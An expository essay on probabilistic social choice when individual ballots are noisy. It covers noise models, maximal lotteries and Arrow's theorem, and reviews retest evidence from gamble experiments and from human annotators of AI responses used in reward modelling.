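# Probabilistic social choice when each voter's own ballot is noisy

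## What is a noisy ballot, and which voting rules are compared?

A noisy ballot is one that the same voter might have filled in differently on another day. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and most of it treats each voter's ranking as fixed. In its probabilistic branch, a voting rule may give each option a probability and then pick the outcome by a random draw.

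Suppose a town council asks a resident whether to spend a grant on a library or a park. She answers the library on Monday, but the park when asked again on Thursday. Each answer is a recorded ballot, the ranking or comparison a voter gives on one occasion. Her underlying preference is what she would report without noise. It may be a ranking or, in richer models, a utility for each option (a number for how much she values it).

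### Why one person gives two answers

The voter may have wanted the library on both days but misread the question or ticked the wrong box on Thursday. She may instead have changed her mind, perhaps because Thursday was sunny, in which case both answers were true when she gave them. Or she may value the library and the park nearly equally, so that almost anything can change her answer.

Economists have a model for each of these readings. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared all three on people choosing between gambles. In a "tremble" model, the person has a fixed preference and errs at a constant rate. In a random preference model, the person draws a fresh preference each time. A Fechner model adds random noise to the difference in value between the options. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025),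 in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, express this by saying that the person picks x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where u is utility and ε is a random error. If x is better, the person picks y only when the error outweighs the gap in utility, so mistakes are more common when the gap is small. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) uses the same structure for choices where the alternative is an offered amount. Each person has one stable amount at which they are indifferent, and random noise shifts that amount a little at each choice.

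People may also vary their answers on purpose. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues model a person who mixes between options because the mixture suits them better than any single option, much as an investor hedges. The noise models that social choice theorists use leave out this behaviour. If each ballot is a random draw from some set of rankings, removing one option can never make the voter less likely to pick any of the others, a property economists call regularity. Deliberate mixing must violate regularity in some cases, because an option chosen as half of a hedge loses its purpose when the other half is removed.

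What a vote count should do depends on how we interpret the noise. If the resident slipped, the Thursday ballot is wrong and the council would like to undo it, but if she really changed her mind, there is nothing to undo. If her preference is weak, a reversed ballot does her little harm, though it moves the count as much as a reversed ballot from someone who cares a great deal.

### How this differs from a jury

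Noise entered voting theory through Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which is about a different problem, judging a fact such as whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the theorem's two assumptions: each juror is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent given the true state of affairs. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right tends to 1 as the jury grows. With p = 0.6, three jurors reach the right verdict by majority about 65 per cent of the time, and 101 jurors about 98 per cent.

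The same idea extends to rankings. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) assume one true order of the options, treat every vote as a noisy estimate of it, and ask how many votes a rule needs to recover that order. Under a standard noise model, the number of votes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options for a large family of majority-based rules, but exponentially for plurality, which counts only first choices.

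None of this applies to the choice between the library and the park. When two jurors disagree, one of them is wrong, but two residents can disagree even if both have reported their preferences perfectly, so there is no independent correct answer for the ballots to converge on. Adding voters does not remove the noise either. Suppose every resident prefers the library and each answer is reversed one time in five. The library's share of the vote will be about 80 per cent whether a thousand people vote or a million. The majority is right in this easy case, but the count wrongly suggests that about a fifth of residents prefer the park.

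### Win rates and four rules

The win rate of x over y is the probability that a random voter, on a random occasion, prefers x to y. The margin is the win rate of x over y minus the win rate of y over x, so a win rate of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.2.

The definition does not distinguish between two kinds of randomness that *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates: different people choose differently, and the same person chooses differently at different times. A win rate of 0.6 could come from a population in which 60 per cent always answer x and 40 per cent always answer y, or from one in which everybody answers x six times out of ten. A rule that works from win rates returns the same result for both. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the term "doubly probabilistic" social choice functions for rules that take a lottery over votes as input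 and give a lottery over options as output.

The rules are easier to understand first without noise. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of probabilistic social choice, uses an election with five voters. Three rank a first, then b, then c. Two rank b first, then c, then a. Candidate a therefore has a win rate of 0.6 over both b and c, while b has a win rate of 1 over c.

Random dictatorship draws one voter, with every voter equally likely, and chooses the option that voter's ballot puts first. Here it chooses a with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5.

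The Copeland rule chooses the option that wins the most pairwise majority contests. Option a wins two, b wins one and c wins none, so the rule chooses a. The size of each majority makes no difference.

The Borda rule chooses the option with the highest average win rate against the others. The averages are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, so Borda chooses b. The more familiar version, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, produces totals of 6, 7 and 2 and the same winner. Option b wins because its unanimous win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

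A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected margin. In symbols, p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) · q(y) · margin(x, y) ≥ 0,

with the sum running over all pairs of options. It is enough to check p against each single option. In the five-voter election the lottery that gives a probability 1 has margins of 0.2 against b and 0.2 against c, so it passes, and it is the only lottery that does.

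That example does not show what the rule is for, but Brandt's next one does. Two voters have the order a, b, c, two have b, c, a and one has c, a, b. A majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c and another prefers c to a, so whichever option wins, some majority would rather have another. The margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, and the maximal lottery chooses a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Its expected margin against b, for instance, is 3/5 × 0.2 − 1/5 × 0.6, which is zero, and its expected margins against a and c are also zero. A maximal lottery always exists because it is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player names an option and the payoff is the margin, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a game has an optimal strategy.

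### Five properties

An option is a Condorcet winner if its win rate is above one half against every other option. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one. In the five-voter election, option a is the Condorcet winner. Copeland and maximal lotteries choose it, Borda does not, and random dictatorship chooses it with probability 3/5.

Pareto efficiency, as used here, requires that an option get probability zero if another option is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. All five voters rank c below b, and all four rules give c probability zero.

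Strategyproofness means that no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. When outcomes are lotteries, the usual definition is Allan Gibbard's from 1977, which requires a voter's true ranking to bring at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, for every set of utilities that fits the true ranking. Borda is not strategyproof, as the five-voter election shows. If one of the three voters who favour a reports a, c, b instead of a, b, c, then b drops to 6 points and ties with a. If a coin toss settles ties, that voter now has an even chance of getting a instead of a certain b. Gibbard's theorem implies that, when no voter is indifferent between options, random dictatorship is the only rule that is strategyproof, efficient and treats all voters equally. Other rules are strategyproof but not efficient. Brandt discusses a version of Borda that draws the winner with probabilities proportional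 to the scores. It is strategyproof, but it gives c a chance of 2/15 even though every voter prefers b to c.

Population consistency requires that if a rule returns the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, it also returns that lottery for the two groups together. Options are clones if they are next to each other on every ballot, and clone invariance requires that adding a clone of one option not change the probability of any option outside the set of clones. Borda violates clone invariance in the five-voter election, where b and c are clones. Without c, Borda chooses a by three votes to two, but adding c makes it choose b, although no one ranks c above b. Copeland violates it in the cyclic election, where a, b and c tie with one win each. If a copy of b is added just below b on every ballot, a and b move up to two wins and c drops out of the tie.

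| Rule | Result for the five voters | Condorcet-consistent | Pareto-efficient | Strategyproof | Population-consistent | Clone-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | a 3/5, b 2/5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximal lotteries | a | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Copeland | a | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Borda | b | no | yes | no | yes | no |

These entries assume strict rankings, and the entry for Copeland's efficiency also assumes no tied pairwise contests. Maximal lotteries satisfy some much weaker forms of strategyproofness, but Brandt notes that a lottery over Copeland winners violates even the weakest form in the survey.

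Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out that a rule without lotteries cannot be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent, which is why Copeland has a "no" in the population column. They prove that once lotteries are allowed, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency, population consistency and clone invariance, given some mild technical conditions. Whether these properties are worth the loss of strategyproofness has long been debated, and noise adds a new consideration.

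### Three models of noise

Constant-flip noise is the simplest kind. Every pairwise answer is reversed with the same probability q, regardless of the voter or the pair. This is the tremble model again, which experimental economists also call the Harless–Camerer model. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, found that it generally performed poorly on data from people who answered every question twice.

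If the flips are independent, the answers may not form a ranking. For a voter whose underlying order is a, b, c, reversing only the comparison of a with c produces a cycle, and so does reversing the other two comparisons but not that one. Together these cases have probability q(1 − q), or 16 per cent when q is 0.2.

Mallows noise deals with the cycles by starting again. The voter compares every pair, errs on each with probability q, and discards the whole attempt if a cycle appears. Caragiannis and his co-authors show where this leads. A ranking that reverses d of the pairs in the voter's underlying ranking needs d errors and no others, so its probability is

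Pr(ranking) = φ^d / Z, with φ = q / (1 − q),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three options and q = 0.2, φ is 0.25. The voter records the underlying order 61 per cent of the time, each of the two orders one swap away 15 per cent, each of the two orders two swaps away 4 per cent, and the full reversal 1 per cent. Throwing out the cycles has a side effect. Neighbours in the underlying ranking still change places 20 per cent of the time, but the top and bottom options do so only about 9 per cent of the time. In the jury setting all voters share the ranking at the centre of this distribution. When the ballots express preferences, each voter has their own.

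Bradley–Terry noise starts from utilities. The probability that a voter records x over y is

Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The parameter β measures how steady the voter is. At β = 0 every answer would be a coin toss, and as β grows the answers follow the utilities more closely. Plackett–Luce noise extends Bradley–Terry noise to whole rankings. The voter fills in the ballot from the top, each time choosing among the remaining options with probabilities proportional to e^(βu), where u is an option's utility. AI developers fit the Bradley–Terry curve to people's comparisons when they train a reward model, a function that gives each AI response a single score.

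Suppose a voter has utilities of 0.9 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.1 for c, and a steadiness of 5. This voter reverses a and b 27 per cent of the time but b and c only 5 per cent. Mallows noise would make both reversals equally likely, because both pairs are adjacent in the voter's ranking.

The logistic curve looks like a convenience, but it follows from a particular picture of the noise. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe voters who perceive a noisy utility û(x) = u(x) + ε(x) for each option and rank the options by what they perceive. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, which means that the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−βt)). To see why Plackett–Luce results, transform each perceived utility into a time, T(x) = e^(−βû(x)). High utilities become short times, so ranking the options by perceived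 utility is the same as ranking them by order of arrival in a race. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives

Pr(T(x) > s) = exp(−s · e^(βu(x))),

which is an exponential waiting time with rate e^(βu(x)). Among independent exponential waiting times, each has a chance of finishing first equal to its own rate divided by the sum of the rates. That is the Plackett–Luce formula for the top place. Exponential waiting times also have no memory, so once the winner is in, the race among the rest starts afresh under the same formula. With only two options in the race, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry curve.

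John Yellott proved the converse in 1977. As *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) states it, independent errors on the scores produce Plackett–Luce rankings only if they are Gumbel errors with identical scales. Normally distributed errors, for example, give a similar but different model. A common scale is a strong assumption about real voters, since some are surely steadier than others.

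The Gumbel term could represent a voter's misperception of a fixed utility or a real change in mood. The ballots would look the same either way, so we cannot determine from the formulas which interpretation of noise is right.

### Recorded ballots and underlying preferences

A property such as Condorcet consistency applies to every possible set of ballots, so a rule that has the property also satisfies it on the recorded, noisy ballots, provided the rule accepts ballots of that kind. Constant-flip noise can produce a cyclic ballot with no top option, which random dictatorship cannot use. Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries can still use it because they need only the pairwise counts.

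A rule that is Condorcet-consistent on the recorded ballots can still fail to choose the Condorcet winner under the voters' underlying preferences. In the five-voter example, suppose one of the three voters who prefer a mistakenly records b, a, c. On the recorded ballots, b now beats a by three votes to two and is the Condorcet winner. Copeland and maximal lotteries both choose b, as Condorcet consistency requires, even though a is the Condorcet winner under the voters' actual preferences. With only five voters, if each answer is reversed one time in five, a keeps its recorded majority over b only about 65 per cent of the time.

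Researchers have taken both standpoints, and their results can look contradictory unless the reader checks which one each paper uses. In smoothed analysis, a method borrowed from computer science, an adversary picks the worst set of preferences it can find, random noise is added, and the researcher judges the rule on the perturbed preferences. Alipour and Goyal use the same kind of perturbation but judge the winner by the utilities that voters had before it. Their standpoint suits the slip and the weak preference, because in both cases a stable preference underlies the ballot.

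It suits a changing preference less well. If the resident really did want the park on Thursday, it is odd to call Monday's view, or some average of the two, her true one. This matters little for average utility. Alipour and Goyal show that if the random terms average zero, each option's average utility across a large electorate is nearly the same with or without them. It matters more for rankings, because a voter whose order of preference truly changes from day to day has no fixed ranking that could be used to define a Condorcet winner. The closest thing to an underlying majority preference is then the win rate across both people and occasions.

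## How much do people's answers vary when they are asked again?

The simplest way to measure the noise in a person's answers is to ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists and economists have done this for decades, mostly with choices between gambles. People who collect human feedback on AI responses seldom do it, so the evidence there is recent and limited.

### Choices between gambles

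In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment with eight students and five gambles, in which bigger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between to make the repeats hard to remember. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more often. For some students these majority choices formed a cycle, with a chosen over b, b over c and c over a, and he concluded that individual preferences can be intransitive.

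Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that one person's answers can cycle over time for the same reason that an electorate's majorities can. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has been teaching. She ranks the places a, b, c on Mondays, b, c, a on Wednesdays and c, a, b on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over a term she picks a over b two-thirds of the time, and does the same for b over c and c over a.

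They therefore tested whether each answer could follow some ranking, with the ranking free to differ from one answer to the next. If so, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

Someone who picks x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time must hold both views at least 80 per cent of the time. If their choices always follow a ranking, they must therefore pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. With five options or fewer, any frequencies that satisfy all inequalities of this kind could come from a mix of rankings. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles,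 only one student failed the test, and did so on two of the three sets.

The test can't show which noise model is right, because all three pass it. Mallows and Plackett–Luce noise are mixes of rankings by construction, and under constant-flip noise the left-hand side never exceeds 1 − q.

All three models rule out majority cycles if the voter has one underlying preference, since the better option always wins more than half the time. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals had such cycles. But *Empirical Tests of Intransitivity Predicted by Models of Risky Choice* reports five studies in which very few people repeated a cyclic pattern when they faced the same choices again. The two findings are compatible, as in the case of the academic, whose majority choices form a cycle even though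 she never has a cyclic preference on any one day.

### Varying on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries and repeated each one three times, far apart and without warning. In six of the choices, one lottery was clearly better. The other four were hard because each lottery had its own advantages.

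Ninety per cent of the students changed at least one answer, almost always on a hard question, but each student had many chances to do so. On any single hard question, between 39 and 51 per cent of students did not give the same answer all three times. Their answers split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs differed. The chance that two answers from the same student differed was therefore between 26 and 34 per cent on a hard question, and 4 per cent or less on the other six questions.

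The experimenters then told the students that questions would be repeated and had them answer seven of the questions again, three times in a row. This time 71 per cent varied their answers. A slip or a change of mood is a poor explanation for different answers given seconds apart. Of 52 students who varied their answers, 41 wrote afterwards that they had done so deliberately, usually to spread their risk, and none said it was a mistake. In a smaller experiment, 57 students chose how to divide money between themselves and two others, which is closer to a political choice, and 42 per cent of them varied their answers.

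It is not settled whether people vary their answers deliberately. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for mixing answers and found that random variation in choice explained most of it, while hedging explained little. Telling people that a question will come three times in a row may also suggest that they should vary their answers. A voter with a single ballot cannot hedge across repeats, but could still toss a coin.

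### How often annotators repeat their own judgements

Developers train reward models on comparisons from annotators, people who read two AI responses and mark the better one. Each annotator usually sees a pair only once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed to check for stable preferences. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train an AI on such comparisons.)

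The most direct measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like AI responses that draw on stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. The other 32 per cent may include answers that changed to "about the same", so the share of reversals could be lower.

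Under constant-flip noise with flip probability q, two answers match if both follow the underlying preference or both reverse it, which has probability (1 − q)² + q². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.2, so a person who contradicts an earlier answer about a third of the time may be misreporting their preference only a fifth of the time.

*Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents that build interactive worlds from video, repeated one question to each rater without announcing it. Eight of the 12 repeat answers matched the originals, which is close to the first figure, but the sample is too small to add much. Raters were much more consistent in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), where people compared two sets of causal claims extracted from a text and gave the same answer again 90.5 per cent of the time. Written rules about which set to prefer probably helped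 them.

Ratings on a scale vary too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and when they rated them again after a long delay, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. But Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the AI's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They were looking for such inconsistencies, so we can't infer from this case how common they are.

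### Agreement between annotators

Most papers report how often different annotators agree, not how often the same person repeats an answer. *DMoERM* (2024) reports 60 to 75 per cent agreement between annotators for earlier preference datasets. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72 per cent, giving half credit when one of the two annotators called a tie. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that new participants matched the existing labels in one public dataset 56.1 per cent of the time. When that dataset was made, researchers and annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time.

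These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. In *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, an average of 74.1 per cent of each five-person panel sided with its majority. Five people tossing coins would average about 69 per cent. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) reports that people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44.0 per cent of the time and directly contradicted each other in only 10 per cent of cases. The remaining cases involved a tie.

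The 68 per cent self-agreement and the 60 to 75 per cent agreement between annotators would be directly comparable only if the same people had judged the same pairs. If the two rates were about equal in that case, nearly all the annotators' disagreement could be noise. Suppose two annotators choose x with probabilities p and r, and every answer is independent. Their average self-agreement then exceeds their agreement with each other by (p − r)², so the two rates are equal only when p = r. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, each matches their own earlier answer 68 per cent of the time, but they match each other only 32 per cent of the time.

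The published figures for self-agreement and for agreement between raters come from different people and different tasks, so they cannot show whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because their answers are noisy. *Video2World*, however, reports both figures for one group. If the three raters on each comparison had shared the same preferences, a self-agreement of two-thirds would make them unanimous about half the time, ignoring ties. They were unanimous on 31 of 81 comparisons, or 38 per cent. That hints at real differences between the raters, but the self-agreement figure comes from only 12 repeats, which is too few to rely on.

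### Which noise model fits people?

Agranov and Ortoleva's students contradicted themselves up to a third of the time on hard questions and almost never on the others, so a noise model with the same flip rate for every question fits badly. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010) instead gives each choice its own error rate, estimated from how often people reverse their answers when asked again.

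Under Bradley–Terry noise, stronger preferences should be steadier, and the AI feedback is consistent with this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had first called a response "much" better preferred it again 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent for "slightly" better. The gap could be due to chance, since these figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons respectively. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) finds a similar pattern between people. When the researchers split listeners into random halves, the two majorities agreed 81 per cent of the time on recordings with plain faults but only 53 per cent of the time on polished commercial speech. This does not show that any individual listener wavered, since steady but opposed tastes would produce the same result.

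The gap in utility cannot fully explain how much answers vary, however. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's easy questions offered a lottery that was never worse than the other and was better by half a token on average. At most 6 per cent of students varied on it. Two of the hard questions had a gap of 7.25 tokens, and over a third of students varied on each. Whether a question was hard still strongly predicted variation after the researchers allowed for each student's attitude to risk. In the later *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva held one option fixed, changed the value of the other, and found that most people chose to randomise over a very wide range of values. A low steadiness β could produce that much variation, but it would also produce frequent mistakes on the half-token question. How easily people can compare two options seems to matter separately from how much better one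 is.

People also differ in how consistently they answer. Regenwetter and colleagues counted cyclic triples of answers across each student's 20 rounds of choices. On the updated version of Tversky's gambles, three of the 18 students had no cycles in 200 triples, while two had 47 and 48, close to the 50 expected from coin tosses. Constant-flip noise with q = 0.2 would give everyone about 32. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, survey evidence that people who like to randomise in one kind of choice tend to do so in others, so consistency may be partly a personal trait. It is hard to predict, though, as Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators.

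In the same study, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. If this pattern holds, a developer can't cancel out the noise by averaging the ratings. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who rates most things near 100 has little room to vary.

Some behaviour contradicts all three models. Suppose a buyer is torn between a small cheap flat and a large expensive one. An agent adds a third flat that is slightly smaller and more expensive than the large one, which makes the large flat more attractive by comparison. This decoy effect violates regularity, so no fixed distribution over rankings can produce it. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) found related systematic inconsistencies when the set of available lotteries grew or shrank. They also designed lotteries in which a usually pays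 more than b, b usually pays more than c, and c usually pays more than a, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. Decoys can arise when a voter ranks a long list, but not when an annotator sees only two responses.

### What a second answer cannot show

People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which makes them seem steadier than they are, so researchers try to disguise repeated questions. In both *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants made moral choices between two patients over several sessions. Six of the choices recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled.

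When people are asked again after a longer gap, they are less likely to remember their first answers but have more time to really change their minds. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers thought the annotator had learned to notice more errors. If so, it would be wrong to treat the changed scores as noise.

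The first question may also influence the second answer. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then, on some trials, secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice the swap in 91 per cent of 200 trials, and some explained why the rejected response was better. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices. Two matching answers might therefore reflect a preference that the first question helped create.

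People can also answer consistently while misunderstanding the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person would appear perfectly consistent on a retest, even if the researchers meant something else by the word.

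## Do random preferences offer a way round Arrow's impossibility theorem?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule meeting a short list of mild conditions makes one voter a dictator: whenever that voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group, whatever the others want. The theorem applies when there are at least three options. The rule must turn every possible set of voters' rankings into a ranking for the group. If every voter prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's order of x and y may depend only on how each voter orders those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

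Majority voting fails because majorities can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Borda fails the independence condition. In the five-voter election, b beats a by 7 points to 6. If the two voters who rank b, c, a switch to b, a, c, then a wins by 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed the order in which they rank a and b.

Arrow's theorem takes a ranking from each voter. A person who gives different answers to the same question a third of the time may have no single ranking, but does have a probability of choosing each option. Pattanaik and Barrett, in *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, consider using these probabilities as the input and making the group's decision a set of probabilities too. If every voter chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time, they see no obvious reason why the group should choose x every time. Probabilities also leave more room for compromise,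 since the group can choose x with probability 2/3 when two voters out of three prefer it.

### Averaging the voters' probabilities

Michael Intriligator proposed the simplest rule of this kind in 1973: the group's probability for each option is the average of the voters' probabilities. If one voter chooses among a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another with 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the group uses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) recommends the same average, followed by a random draw. Drawing a voter at random and letting that voter choose gives the same probabilities, so the average rule is random dictatorship with noisy voters.

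Intriligator gave three axioms for the rule. Group probabilities must exist for every set of voters' probabilities. An option that no voter would ever choose must get probability zero. If any voter's probability for an option rises, the group's must rise too, by the same amount whichever voter it is. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2024) note in *Settling the Score* that in 1977 Rice found a mistake in Intriligator's argument and proposed a repair.

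Elkind and her co-authors also single out the average rule, in a setting where each voter proposes how to divide a budget. With three or more options, it is the only rule that treats voters equally, makes each option's share depend only on the shares that voters give that option, and adopts any share on which all voters agree. Suppose one voter moves 0.1 from option b to option c. The group's share for option a cannot change, so c must gain exactly what b loses. This holds from every starting point, so a shift of 0.1 by that voter always has the same effect, and the group's share is a weighted sum of the voters' shares. The weights add up to one because the rule adopts any share on which all voters agree, and they are equal because the rule treats voters equally.

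The average rule also satisfies natural counterparts of two of Arrow's conditions. Binary independence requires that the group's probability of choosing x over y depend only on the voters' probabilities for that pair. Binary unanimity requires that if every voter chooses x over y with probability at least t, the group does too. The rule also has no dictator. Whether the rule avoids Arrow's theorem therefore depends on what replaces his requirement that the group have a ranking.

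### If the group draws a ranking at random

One possible replacement is to require that the group behave as if it drew a ranking from a lottery and followed it. Salvador Barberà and Hugo Sonnenschein studied this requirement in 1978 for voters with fixed rankings. They assumed binary independence and that the group always follows a unanimous preference. Each set of voters S then has a number v(S), the probability that the group ranks x above y when the members of S do and everyone else ranks y above x. This number is the same for every pair of options x and y.

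These numbers limit how much two groups can gain by joining forces. Let S and T be groups with no members in common. Suppose the members of S rank x, z, y, the members of T rank y, x, z, and everyone else ranks z, y, x. Only S prefers x to y, only T prefers y to z, and exactly S and T together prefer x to z. Any ranking that puts x above z must also put x above y or y above z, so

v(S and T together) ≤ v(S) + v(T).

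McLennan's *Randomized preference aggregation* (1980) strengthens this to an equality when there are at least six options. Each voter then has a weight, and a group's power is the sum of its members' weights. With fewer options, the inequality can be strict. For example, it holds if, among three voters, one who disagrees with the other two gets her way with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. Sprumont's *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (2025) cites a proof that, with up to five options, inequalities like this one on triples of options guarantee that some lottery over rankings produces the pairwise probabilities. The 0.4 rule is therefore possible with five options, but McLennan's result excludes it with six.

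Other researchers changed the assumptions and still found limits on group power. *The structure of coalitional power under probabilistic group decision rules* (Bandyopadhyay, Pattanaik and Deb, 1982) requires only that group preferences avoid cycles, and finds a similar inequality for the power to veto. *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference* (2003) derives additive weights by assuming that extra support never hurts an option and that no outcome is fixed in advance, without assuming that the group follows unanimous preferences.

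All these limits concern choices between two options, and pairwise probabilities do not determine the probabilities of choosing among three. In Sprumont's example, half the voters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a. Voters split evenly on every pair, and random dictatorship chooses a or c. If half rank a, c, b and half rank b, c, a, voters still split evenly on every pair, but random dictatorship now chooses a or b.

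*Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules* (Pattanaik and Peleg, 1986) proves a result for larger menus. It assumes that an option gets no probability if everyone prefers another available option, and that the group's choice from any menu depends only on the voters' rankings of the options on it. It also assumes regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to win. With at least four options and strict rankings, the rule must then be a random dictatorship, possibly with unequal weights, on every menu that leaves out at least one option. If there are at least two more options than voters, the rule must also be a random dictatorship on the full menu. Pattanaik and Peleg do not call this an impossibility theorem, because random dictatorship may lack the faults of an ordinary dictatorship.

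If ballots are noisy and voters' weights are additive, a voter with weight α who records x over y with probability p adds αp to the group's probability of choosing x. The sum over all voters is a weighted version of Intriligator's average.

Lotteries can also avoid Arrow's conclusion when voters' ballots have no noise. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) let the group compare lotteries over options and drop the requirement that its preferences be transitive. They also let voters rank the options in any order. Under mild technical conditions, they prove that a rule can then meet Arrow's other conditions and treat voters equally only if each voter prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the option that the voter ranks higher. If voters have such preferences, exactly one rule meets these requirements, and its best outcomes are the maximal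 lotteries.

### Luce's choice axiom

Pattanaik and Barrett hold the group to a stricter standard than a random ranking. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s that the odds between two options should stay the same whatever else is on the menu. A resident who chooses the library three times as often as the park, when those are the only options, must still choose it three times as often when the council adds a swimming pool. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states Luce's theorem that, if all choice probabilities are positive, this axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight w and

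P(x from a menu) = w(x) / (sum of the weights on the menu).

The first choices of a voter with Plackett–Luce noise follow this formula, with w = e^(βu).

Averages of such voters generally break the axiom. Suppose one voter gives a, b and c weights of 9, 3 and 1, and another gives them equal weights.

| Probability | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with weights 9:3:1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
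| Voter with weights 1:1:1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

A probability of 0.625 means odds of 5 to 3. Under Luce's axiom the odds multiply, so the odds of a over c should be 25 to 9, a probability of about 0.735, but the averaged probability is only 0.70. The averaged probabilities also violate the axiom when all three options are available, because adding c raises the odds of a against b from 1.67 to 1.82.

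This matters for AI training because a reward model predicts comparisons from the differences between its scores. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out that one set of scores can reproduce the average win rates only if the log odds sum to zero around every triple. In the example, the log odds of a over b, b over c and c over a sum to about 0.17, so no single set of scores can reproduce the win rates exactly.

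Luce's axiom is not obviously right for a group, or even for one person. Suppose a resident is equally likely to choose the library or the park, and the council adds a second park plan almost identical to the first. The axiom requires all three to have equal chances, so the library's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A resident torn between a library and a park would probably still choose the library with probability 1/2. Pattanaik and Barrett concede that the axiom describes people poorly in many contexts, but defend it as a standard of consistency for the group. They quote Luce's remark that regularity was the only general property experiments had never contradicted, though experiments showing the decoy effect have since contradicted it.

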